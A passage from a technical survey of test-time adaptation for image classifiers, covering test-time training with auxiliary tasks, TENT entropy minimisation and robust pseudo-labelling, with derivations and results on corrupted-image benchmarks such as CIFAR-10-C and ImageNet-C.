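where ψ is whatever loss the method uses without labels, ℓ is the true task loss, α is positive, and ζ allows for some misalignment. They assume this only for parameters within a fixed distance of the source model's, and think it unlikely to hold everywhere. An online method that drifts far enough therefore leaves the region that the theory covers.

### The results of 2020

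Sun and colleagues compared TTT with two frozen networks, an ordinary classifier and one trained jointly on classification and rotation. The second comparison is the important one, because joint training alone lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 8.9% to 8.1%.

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the standard version beat joint training on every corruption. The online version often beat joint training by more than ten points and was never more than 0.2 points worse. It reduced the error by more than 24 points on each of the three kinds of noise and by 38 on pixelation, and its error averaged 20.4% over the 15 corruptions. Mirza and colleagues reported an error of 31.4% for TTT when they compared it with DUA, but they probably used a weaker configuration of TTT.

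Sun and colleagues also compared online TTT with a more demanding baseline, unsupervised domain adaptation using the same rotation task. That method trained on the entire unlabelled test set in advance, whereas online TTT had only the images that had already arrived. Online TTT still had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and its average error was 20.4%, against 22.6% for domain adaptation. The researchers attribute this to domain adaptation having to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, while TTT can forget the clean ones.

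On ImageNet-C, they also plotted accuracy along the stream, averaged over a window of 100 images. On corrupted images, it had risen considerably by the 10,000th image and was still rising at the 50,000th. For many corruptions, online TTT more than tripled accuracy. On the original photographs, accuracy stayed flat along the stream, with an overall loss of 0.1 points. So the extractor seems to accumulate useful information about the corruption.

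Those streams were shuffled and had one fixed corruption each, which is the easy case for a continual method. In another experiment, the noise increased steadily from the lowest severity to the highest. Every method made more errors as the noise increased, but online TTT's error rose more slowly than joint training's. Online TTT also beat domain adaptation on two of the three noise types. This gradual change is closer to what a car encounters when driving into thickening fog, although the classes were still mixed at random.

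TTT gave smaller gains on natural shifts. On CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected test set on which TENT did not help, standard TTT lowered the error to 15.9%, from 16.7% with joint training alone. On still frames from videos in 30 classes, a network trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 62.7%. Joint training raised this to 63.5%, standard TTT to 63.8% and online TTT to 64.3%.

### What aeroplanes and cars show about rotation

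Seven of the video classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so Sun and colleagues shrank the frames from those classes and tested their CIFAR-10 network on them. TTT raised accuracy from 41.4% to 45.4%, but unevenly.

| Class | Ordinary classifier | Joint training | Standard TTT | Online TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 67.9% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Bird | 35.8% | 36.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Car | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
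| Dog | 14.7% | 15.5% | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| Cat | 52.0% | 52.0% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Horse | 42.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Ship | 66.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| All seven | 41.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.4% |

For aeroplanes, updating at test time added nothing to the gain from joint training. Sun and colleagues looked at the frames and found two likely reasons. Most frames had black margins on two sides, so the network could infer much of the angle from the margins without looking at the aeroplane. And when an aeroplane is surrounded by sky, even a person often can't tell which way up the picture should be. In both cases, the extractor would learn little about aeroplanes from the gradient.

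Dogs fit this explanation well, because they have an obvious right way up and their accuracy rose by about six points. Cars have an equally obvious right way up, but their accuracy didn't change. The gain on ships, from 66.7% to 77.8%, may rest on very few frames, because those figures are six ninths and seven ninths. An informative rotation task seems to be necessary for TTT to help, but the result for cars suggests that it isn't sufficient.

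Gandelsman and colleagues selected the five ImageNet classes where a standard network's accuracy changed least when the images were turned by 90 degrees. Most of these images were views from above, where any orientation looks plausible. Updating on rotation prediction lowered accuracy on these classes. The researchers add that rotation is too easy to predict in outdoor scenes, because the horizon alone reveals the angle.

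### TTT++ and overfitting to the auxiliary task

Even an informative auxiliary task can reduce accuracy on the main task if the extractor adapts to it too well. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *TTT++* with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The main task was to identify which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to predict which side of a dividing line it lay on. They then shifted and rotated all the points in 150 configurations. TTT helped after mild shifts, but after large ones it could improve on the auxiliary task by moving the features to where the main head misclassified them.

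They also calculated where this ends. Suppose training continues until the features contain nothing about the class beyond what the auxiliary label reveals. Under some further assumptions, the accuracy on the main task is then

Σₛ P(s) · Σ_c P(c | s)²

where s runs over the auxiliary labels and c over the classes. With two classes and an auxiliary label that indicates the right one 90% of the time, this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Rotation does far worse. The angle is chosen at random, so each of ten equally common classes has a probability of 10% whatever the angle, and the formula gives 10 × 0.1² = 10%, which is pure chance. Ten small steps don't go nearly that far, but more training on rotation is clearly not always better.

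TTT++ makes two main changes. The first is to keep the features where the main head expects them. After training, the developers store the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features over the source images. At test time, the method adds a penalty

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

where μ′ and Σ′ come from recent test images. This is a relative of the re-estimation in the previous section, but it also covers how features vary together, and it works through gradients. It probably has the same weakness too, because the analysis assumes that the classes are as common in the test data as in training.

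The second change replaces rotation with contrastive learning as the auxiliary task. The system makes two altered versions of each image in a batch, and the auxiliary head maps each version to a short list of numbers. The loss is low when the two versions of one image get similar lists and different images get dissimilar ones. Liu and colleagues chose this task because features learned from it were known to transfer well to classification. Their table of ResNet-50 errors shows the effect of each change separately.

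| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 61.2% | 12.1% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 15.7% | 43.3% | 14.1% |
| TENT | 12.6% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| TTT with rotation | 14.3% | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| TTT with contrastive task | 10.7% | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| TTT++ | 9.8% | 34.1% | 9.5% |

On the corruptions, TTT with the rotation task was only slightly better than using new normalisation statistics and worse than TENT. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C came from the better task, and the penalty added another 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10.1 (last column), all three forms of TTT did better than no adaptation, while the two methods that adapt normalisation layers did worse.

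However, TTT++ no longer works on a single image. The contrastive loss needs other images for comparison, and the penalty needs enough of them to estimate a covariance matrix. Liu and colleagues used batches of 256, plus a queue of features from earlier batches when there were 100 classes.

### Reconstructing hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues still adapted the model to one image at a time, but wanted a task that was neither trivial nor impossible. They used a masked autoencoder, which divides an image into patches (196, for example), hides 75% of them, and learns to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels. The task works for any photograph, because nearby pixels are related whichever way up the picture is.

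The network is again Y-shaped, but built from vision transformers. An encoder replaces the shared extractor, and the auxiliary head is a decoder that reconstructs the pixels. For each test image, the method takes 20 gradient steps on batches of 128 differently masked copies of the image, classifies the unmasked image, and then resets the weights. Freezing the decoder made a negligible difference, as freezing the rotation head had.

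Gandelsman and colleagues could not get good accuracy from the joint training used in the original method, so they took an encoder already trained on reconstruction, froze it, and trained only a main head on top. Fine-tuning the encoder for classification gave a more accurate model when there were no test-time updates, but it worked poorly with TTT. The encoder had acquired features useful only for recognition, and reconstruction at test time destroyed them while the main head still depended on them.

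The method raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity from 32.1% to 43.3%, with gains on all 15 corruptions. It also helped on the five classes that rotation had harmed. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs on which new normalisation statistics had not helped, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. Gains were between 0.2 and 1.2 points on a century of American school portraits, where the network had to tell men from women.

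Their theory describes a bias-variance trade-off. A frozen model is biased towards the training data, while a model fitted only to the test image would be unbiased but very noisy, because it has seen only one example. Taking some steps from the trained weights gives a model between these extremes. They prove that some amount of adaptation beats none on average for linear models with corruptions that only rotate the input space. This result addresses their complaint about the older theorem because it concerns a concrete task, but real corruptions and networks are far from those assumptions.

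### Fitting the two tasks together

Besides masked reconstruction, Xiao and Snoek list other successors to rotation, including clustering and telling clean features from noisy ones, and warn that each needs careful coupling to the main task. A strong auxiliary task does not guarantee that test-time updates will help. *MT3* (2021) trained a classifier jointly with a task similar to contrastive learning, and before adaptation it was on average 7.3 points more accurate than the network trained jointly with rotation. But updating it on test images lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points on average, whereas updating the rotation network had raised accuracy by 2.3. *MT3* therefore includes adaptation in training, so that the network learns to classify well after an update on the auxiliary task.

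*CTA* (Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues, 2025) measured the conflict inside a Y-shaped network with a contrastive task. Over 20 passes of adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, the distance between the network's features and those its main head was trained on grew from 83.0 to 107.5. The penalty in TTT++ is meant to limit this drift.

Their method avoids the shared stem by training one network with labels and a second with the contrastive loss, then teaching the second to produce the same features as the first. At test time, it combines the first network's head with the second network's extractor and uses only the contrastive loss for updates. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the ordinary classifier had 66.0% accuracy, while the combined network had 71.7% before adaptation and 87.4% after it. A version without the matching stage reached 82.9%, so matching the features added 4.5 points. TTT++ reached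 81.5% in the same tests. Its 18.5% error was nearly twice what Liu and colleagues had reported, which is another reason not to compare figures across papers.

The best way to train on two tasks may also depend on the tasks. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compared joint training with training on the auxiliary task first and fine-tuning afterwards. Rotation and masked reconstruction generally benefited more from joint training, whereas contrastive features often transferred better with the two-stage method. This supports the original design of TTT but conflicts with Gandelsman and colleagues' trouble with joint training. The comparison used frozen models, so it doesn't show which method adapts better.

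In *IT3*, Durasov, Shocher and colleagues (2024) instead do without a hand-designed task, objecting that rotation and masking only make sense for images. They give the network a second input, which during training is either the correct label or a blank, and train it to output the correct label in both cases. At test time, the network first predicts with the blank, and a frozen copy then predicts again with that first prediction as its second input. The loss is the difference between the two outputs. The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the second prediction could move towards a wrong first one. The method also works on tables of numbers and on the aerodynamics of wings. A designed task is still the usual choice where one is available, and Niu and colleagues recommend TTT mainly when developers can prepare the model in advance and design a relevant task.

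Test-time training has since spread to language models. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) attributes its benefits there, even without a distribution shift, to specialisation on the task at hand. *Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies rotation prediction to models that answer questions about images. Its method, RoTTT, shows the model an image beside a rotated copy and trains it to state the direction and angle of rotation in words. RoTTT updates a small set of added weights, which it resets for each question. Because the model can answer in text, it needs no auxiliary head or joint training. The largest gain was 2.0 points, from 42.6 to 44.6 on a test of multi-step reasoning, and most gains were well under one point. On this evidence, rotation helps these models much less than it helped small classifiers on corrupted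 images.

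## Minimising the entropy of predictions (TENT)

TENT, short for "test entropy", needs no second task, because it takes its signal from the classifier's own predictions. It lowers the entropy of those predictions, which measures how spread out each one is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class, and reaches its maximum, log C, when the probability is spread evenly over C classes. The sign classifier's earlier prediction of 84%, 11% and 4% has an entropy of 0.52, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

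Researchers had already used entropy as an extra loss term in training, but Wang and colleagues were the first to make it the only loss at test time. Maharana and colleagues describe it as the basis of most continual methods. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses a model's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning and names TENT as the most relevant earlier work.

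### The argument for lowering entropy

The case for TENT has three steps:

1. Predictions with lower entropy are more often right.
2. Corruption raises entropy, and the classification loss rises with it.
3. Lowering entropy should therefore lower the error.

Wang and colleagues support the first two steps with measurements on CIFAR-100-C. Low-entropy predictions had lower error rates. Entropy and loss both rose as the corruption became more severe, and the two had a strong rank correlation.

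But the first step can fail. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that entropy is an unreliable measure of confidence when a shift breaks a spurious correlation. Suppose nearly all the stop signs in the training photographs stood in front of brick walls, and the classifier learned to rely on the bricks. In a new city, it might wrongly label other signs near brick walls as stop signs, with very low entropy.

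The third step is weaker still, because it infers cause from correlation. High entropy may only be a symptom of a bad representation, and it can be lowered without improving the representation. Doubling the sign classifier's logits from (4, 2, 1) to (8, 4, 2) cuts the entropy from 0.52 to 0.11 without changing the predicted class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists two shortcuts that entropy minimisation can take, which are inflating the logits in this way and pushing every image towards the same dominant class. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, think inflation is rarely a problem in test-time adaptation because the final layer stays frozen. But earlier layers can still enlarge the features that reach the final layer, so freezing it probably doesn't rule out inflation.

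Wang and colleagues tested whether classification loss falls when entropy does. They adapted a model to each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C and measured the change in each quantity. Both fell in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. So TENT usually helped on this benchmark, but the fall in entropy only weakly predicted how much.

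### One step per batch

TENT requires a trained model that outputs probabilities and allows gradients to pass through it. Before the first batch, the system discards the source means and variances in the normalisation layers and freezes every weight except the affine parameters γ and β. For each batch, it then does the following:

1. Pass the images through the network. Each normalisation layer in turn standardises its channels with the batch's own mean and variance, then applies the current γ and β.
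2. Return the resulting predictions to the users.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average over the batch.
4. Take one gradient step on γ and β in every normalisation layer, with learning rate η:

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ

β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

The new statistics affect the current batch, but the gradient step takes effect only from the next one, so the first batch gets only test-batch normalisation. A system could run the current batch through the network again after the update, but Wang and colleagues skip this by default to save computation.

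The update diagram in the TENT paper has a plus sign before each gradient, which would raise the entropy. This must be a mistake, because a copy of the code, *tent.py*, passes the mean entropy to an ordinary optimiser, which minimises it. The code also has an episodic option that restores the source model before each batch. With the default of one step per batch, that option makes the gradient step useless, because the system discards the new γ and β before using them.

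TENT updates under 1% of the parameters because, without the training data, the weights are the only record of what the model learned, and changing all of them could destroy it. The experiments mostly support this. Updating every parameter never improved on the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then did harm. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects must recognise real ones, TENT cut the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, but updating everything except the final classifier cut it to 39.6%. This may be because the model needs to change more when the shift is larger.

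### The gradient of entropy

To see what a step does to a prediction, take the derivative of H with respect to the logit z of one class, k. The softmax function gives

∂pᵢ/∂zₖ = pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ)

where δᵢₖ is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σᵢ (log pᵢ + 1) · pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ)

= −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H, so the expression simplifies to

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

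Gradient descent on the entropy H raises the logit of any class whose probability is above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. The most probable class is never below this threshold, because H is an average of −log p over the classes and can't be smaller than that class's −log p, which is the lowest.

Suppose the sign classifier gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.898, so the threshold is e^(−0.898), or about 0.41. The last column below shows the probabilities after a step of size 1 taken directly on the logits.

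| Class | Probability | Gradient | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | −0.232 | 0.68 |
| Give way | 0.3 | +0.092 | 0.24 |
| Speed limit | 0.1 | +0.140 | 0.08 |

The step raises the probability of "stop" whether or not the sign is a stop sign. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.51 to 0.39 if it is a stop sign, but rises from 1.20 to 1.41 if it is a give-way sign. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, so that such signs were stop signs 60% of the time, sharpening them would make the predictions slightly worse on average, raising the loss from 0.898 to 0.911.

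The gradient is zero when the model is certain, because H = 0, the leading class has log p = 0, and the other classes have p = 0. It is also zero when the probabilities are exactly uniform, because log p = −log C cancels H = log C. Images between these extremes therefore have the most influence. With two classes, the gradient is largest when the model gives the leading class a probability of about 82%.

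### Why one image is not enough

TENT optimises a batch of predictions over parameters that all the images share, which prevents what Wang and colleagues call the trivial solution. If it could adjust each image's logits separately, the leading class would always get the largest increase, so the entropy would fall to zero without changing any predicted label. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to come from sharing parameters across images.

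A toy example shows how it can. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only stop signs from give-way signs, using a single score s that is positive for "stop" and negative for "give way". If s is the difference between the two logits and p is the probability of "stop", the gradient formula becomes

∂H/∂s = −s · p(1 − p)

The only adjustable parameter is a shift β, which starts at zero and is added to every score. In fog, three stop signs score 2, 1.5 and −0.2, and three give-way signs score −5, −4 and −4. The classifier gets the third stop sign wrong because its score is negative. The table shows how much each image contributes to a gradient descent step on β.

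| True class | Score | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | +0.21 |
| Stop | 1.5 | +0.22 |
| Stop | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Give way | −5 | −0.03 |
| Give way | −4 | −0.07 |
| Give way | −4 | −0.07 |

The contributions add up to +0.21, so β rises. The misclassified sign's contribution is negative, but the two correct stop signs outweigh it. Once β passes 0.2, all six signs are classified correctly, and with small steps β settles near 1.5. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) describes a similar effect in real networks. The gradients of correctly classified images tend to point in similar directions, and most of the wrong predictions lose confidence under TENT, even though minimising the entropy of each one alone would make it more confident.

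An enormous β would give much lower entropy than β = 1.5. The classifier would collapse onto one class, calling every sign a stop sign with near certainty, and the entropy would be almost zero. Adaptation finds the useful solution at β = 1.5 because it starts nearby and takes small steps.

Sharing also explains why Wang and colleagues say that TENT can't adapt episodically to a single image. Segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, is an exception because one image contains a whole batch of predictions. They adapted a model trained on video game scenes to real street photographs. The overlap between its predicted regions and the correct ones, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 28.8 to 35.8 with ordinary TENT, and to 36.4 when they adapted the model to each photograph separately for ten steps.

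### The original results

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, TENT had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for test-batch normalisation alone. The best result from robust training was 47.4%, which required extra training on adversarial noise and images restyled with external pictures. TENT adapted while classifying the stream, using one gradient per image. A second pass, which let it adapt to the test set before making its predictions, reduced the error to 42.3%.

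TENT could be compared with methods that need the source data on the smaller benchmarks. The errors are for the highest corruption severity, and all the adaptive methods could use the full test set before predicting.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Self-supervised domain adaptation | 16.7% | 47.0% |
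| TTT | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| TENT | 14.3% | 37.3% |

TENT beat every other method on both benchmarks, but most of its advantage over the source model came from the new statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, they accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points, and minimising entropy added the other 3.0. On CIFAR-100-C, minimising entropy added 5.3 points.

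Wang and colleagues also checked whether TENT had only fitted the particular images it saw. They adapted the model to corrupted training images and then tested it on the usual test set. With equal numbers of images, its error differed by less than 0.1 points from that of a model adapted to the test images, so the new γ and β apparently captured something general about the corruption.

TENT's results on digit recognition were mixed. A network trained on SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street, had an error of 18.2% on MNIST, which contains plain handwritten digits. One pass of TENT cut this to 10.0%, and a hundred passes cut it to 6.5%. In the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Domain adaptation with a self-supervised task reached an error of 38.7% on the same shift, so the images contained enough information to do much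 better.

This failure fits the argument about shared parameters. When seven predictions in ten are wrong, the correct ones may no longer outweigh the wrong ones. *ZeroSiam* also finds that entropy gradients are less reliable and collapse is more likely when the source model is weak. But later experiments suggest that the proportion of correct predictions isn't the whole explanation.

### Clusters that form and then drift

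Press and colleagues tested whether TENT depends on the images that the model already classifies correctly. They took ImageNet photographs with medium-strength Gaussian noise, removed the images that the pre-trained model got right, and adapted the model to the rest. The removed images made up 45% of the set, and the model's predictions on them had much lower entropy than average, so on the usual argument they should have been the most useful for adaptation.

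Accuracy on a separate set of images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. The toy classifier above could not improve this way, because without the correct signs its only remaining image pushes β the wrong way.

Their explanation is that minimising entropy pulls the embeddings of similar images into tighter clusters and moves the clusters apart. Embeddings are the features that the network computes for each image just before the final layer. A group of misclassified images can therefore still help the network find the structure of the noisy data. This improves accuracy as long as the clusters stay close to where the frozen final layer expects each class.

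To test this, Press and colleagues ran TENT on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on three corruption benchmarks, using images from 16 broad classes. Accuracy rose and then fell, and the clusters tightened in both phases in over 98% of cases. While accuracy was rising, the clusters stayed near the training embeddings, and tighter clusters were associated with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). While it was falling, the clusters drifted away from those embeddings, and greater drift was associated with larger drops in accuracy (a correlation of −0.79).

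This account is better than the original one because it covers both the success and the failure. But it is still mostly correlational, and it seems to conflict with a finding by Wang and colleagues. They found that re-estimating the statistics moved the features closer to those for uncorrupted images, while TENT moved them further away. TENT's features were closer to those of a model trained on the corrupted images with the correct labels. Both studies may be right, because one measured individual channels and the other measured class clusters.

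The turning point varies with the data, and finding it directly would require labels. As an indirect check, Press and colleagues count how many predictions on a fixed set of images change during adaptation, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. Many changes suggest that the images were poorly clustered before adaptation. Their estimates of the model's original accuracy from this count were off by 5.75 points on average over 23 datasets.

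The entropy can't provide this warning. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), Shamsi, Guo and colleagues ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on images with severe zoom blur. They processed one image at a time and changed only the random seed between runs.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
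| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The entropies are almost identical, but the accuracies differ by up to 12 points, and the run with the lowest entropy is the second worst. Shamsi and colleagues conclude that many settings of the normalisation parameters satisfy the objective equally well, and that the images alone do not determine which one adaptation reaches. They therefore adapt several copies of the parameters, push them apart and average their predictions, which improved accuracy by roughly one to four points in their harder tests.

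*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, finds that a shift makes some clusters merge, so the model predicts certain classes too often before any adaptation starts. Entropy minimisation then makes the model predict those classes even more often.

### Why entropy and not another loss

Many functions reward confidence, and nothing so far shows that entropy is the best of them. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for the best one by experiment. They used a small neural network as the loss and trained it on labelled corrupted images to maximise the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier after adaptation. On the 15 test corruptions, the learned loss gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for TENT.

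When they plotted the learned loss, it looked almost exactly like entropy with the logits divided by a constant, called a temperature. Using that formula directly gave 12.32%. But when they repeated the search with a classifier trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy, the learned loss resembled a negative squared error. The best loss for adaptation seems to depend on the loss used in training.

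Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, written in terms of the logits h and the correct label y (a list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere):

L(h, y) = log Σᵢ exp(hᵢ) − Σᵢ yᵢhᵢ

The derivative of L with respect to h is p − y, where p is the model's softmax output. If the logits are close to the best possible ones for the label y, this derivative is close to zero, so y is close to p. Replacing the unknown y with p turns L into −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, the entropy. Entropy is therefore a label-free approximation to the training loss, but only for a model whose predictions on the new images are already nearly correct. The MNIST-trained network's predictions on SVHN were not, so the approximation is not justified there.

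Entropy is the cross-entropy between a prediction and itself. If TENT treated the prediction p as a fixed label y, the derivative p − y would be zero and TENT would learn nothing. The whole gradient therefore comes from letting the label sharpen along with the prediction.

The gradient of entropy has a drawback even for a model trained with cross-entropy. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) points out that as adaptation proceeds, most predictions become confident and stop contributing, so the uncertain ones dominate the updates. It proposes losses based on the ratio between the leading class's probability and the rest, because the gradients of these losses do not vanish at high confidence.

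Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, trace the same weakness to two opposing parts of the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Minimising the first part rewards the classes that already score highest, while minimising the second penalises them. For confident predictions, the two effects nearly cancel. In tests with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, TENT raised accuracy from 31.5% to 40.0% when each corruption was handled separately, and minimising the first part alone raised it to 41.7%. But with a vision transformer, TENT reached 53.1% and minimising the first part alone reached 48.6%, so the penalty is sometimes useful.

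Their own method rescales the reward so that images with confident predictions keep their influence. It also replaces the penalty with one based on a running average of the model's recent predictions, to restrain classes that the model predicts too often. This reached 44.8% with the ResNet-50 and 61.5% with the transformer, which are large improvements over TENT from changing only the loss. However, the method still trains the model on its own outputs, with no independent check on which of them are wrong.

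## Learning from the model's own labels with a robust loss (RPL)

Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) also trains a model on its own outputs. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, treat these outputs as labels but assume that many are wrong, so they replace the usual loss with one designed for training data that contains labelling mistakes. Like TENT, RPL needs only a trained classifier and unlabelled images, and it usually updates only the affine parameters γ and β.

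### Teachers, students and pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a prediction used as if it were the correct answer. A teacher network makes the prediction, and a student network trains on it. Both start as copies of the source model. The teacher assigns probability tⱼ to class j, and the student assigns it probability pⱼ.

A hard pseudo-label is the teacher's most probable class, i, and the student's loss is −log pᵢ. A soft pseudo-label keeps all the teacher's probabilities, and the loss is −Σⱼ tⱼ log pⱼ. If the teacher gives a sign 60% for "stop", 30% for "give way" and 10% for "speed limit", the hard label is "stop" and the soft label is all three probabilities.

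Entropy minimisation is soft pseudo-labelling in which one network is both teacher and student. Setting tⱼ = pⱼ turns the loss into TENT's loss, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, and every gradient step changes teacher and student together. TENT learns only because its label sharpens along with its prediction. Pseudo-labelling holds the label constant, so a student whose prediction already matches a soft label learns nothing from it.

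That probably explains why soft pseudo-labels did so badly in Rusak and colleagues' tests. They tuned their methods on four ImageNet-C corruptions outside the usual 15. On these, an unadapted ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 69.5, and new normalisation statistics reduced it to 60.2. Soft pseudo-labels reduced it only to 60.1, while hard ones reduced it to 53.8. A hard label puts 100% of the probability on one class, so the student's prediction never matches it exactly and the gradient doesn't vanish.

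### Why cross-entropy is sensitive to wrong labels

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, so training on them is a form of learning with noisy labels. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) explains why cross-entropy works poorly in this setting. If p is the model's probability for the given label, the gradient of −log p is −(1/p)∇p. The factor 1/p gives the most weight to the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This concentrates training on the difficult examples when the labels are correct, but also on the wrong labels when some are noisy.

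The mean absolute error is more tolerant. For a classifier it equals 1 − p, up to a constant factor, and its gradient −∇p has no such weighting. Suppose a fraction η of the labels is wrong and the mistakes fall evenly on the other C − 1 classes. The values of 1 − pⱼ over all C classes always add up to C − 1, so the expected loss for an image whose true class has probability p is

(1 − η)(1 − p) + η/(C − 1) · [(C − 1) − (1 − p)] = (1 − ηC/(C − 1)) · (1 − p) + η

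The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as η is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten classes.

However, networks learn slowly with this loss. In Zhang and Sabuncu's test on CIFAR-100, a network trained with mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven.

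### The generalised cross-entropy loss

Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise is the generalised cross-entropy loss,

ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q

with q between 0 and 1. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, the mean absolute error. For very small q, p^q is approximately 1 + q log p, so the loss approaches −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy.

To see what it does to a pseudo-label, hold the label i fixed and differentiate with respect to the logit zₖ of any class k. Using the softmax derivative from the previous section,

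∂ℓ/∂zₖ = −pᵢ^(q−1) · ∂pᵢ/∂zₖ

= −pᵢ^(q−1) · pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ)

= pᵢ^q · (pₖ − δᵢₖ)

The bracketed term in the last line is the gradient of cross-entropy, so the new loss multiplies that gradient by pᵢ^q. Rusak and colleagues use q = 0.8. The table shows the gradient on the logit of the labelled class.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy gradient | Multiplier | RPL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.92 | −0.09 |
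| 0.4 | −0.60 | 0.48 | −0.29 |
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The image at 0.4 still has about three times as much influence as the one at 0.9, compared with six times under cross-entropy. The last row could occur with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where even the most probable class may get only 5%. Cross-entropy would give this near-guess the largest gradient of the three.

However, the multiplier depends on confidence, not on whether the label is right. A wrong label with a probability of 0.9 still gets a multiplier of 0.92. RPL uses the model's most probable class as the label, so a low p indicates only low confidence, whereas in ordinary training it indicates that the model's prediction conflicts with a label from outside. The tolerance result above doesn't apply either, because a classifier's mistakes aren't spread evenly over the other classes. For example, it might classify a foggy stop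 sign as a give-way sign nearly every time.

For each batch, RPL does the following:

1. Pass the images through the teacher and take the most probable class for each image as its label.
2. Compute the student's loss (1 − p^q)/q for each image and average over the batch.
3. Take one gradient step on γ and β in every normalisation layer, treating the labels as constants.
4. Copy the student's parameters to the teacher.

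Copying after every step makes the teacher and student identical at the start of each batch, so a single network is enough. Rusak and colleagues also tested a version that copies once per pass over the data. In most experiments, they also re-estimated the normalisation statistics on the test images.

### Results on ImageNet-C

RPL's best-known result is an mCE of 22.0%, a record at the time, with EfficientNet-L2. This network has 480 million parameters, its training included 300 million additional images, and it already scored 28.3% without adaptation. With RPL, a ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 50.5%. The two networks differ so much that RPL's effect can be judged only by each network's change from its own baseline. The table shows mCE on the 15 usual corruptions, and "robust training" means training on heavily distorted images.

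| Network | Source model | Entropy minimisation | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, robust training | 53.6 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, robust training | 44.5 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

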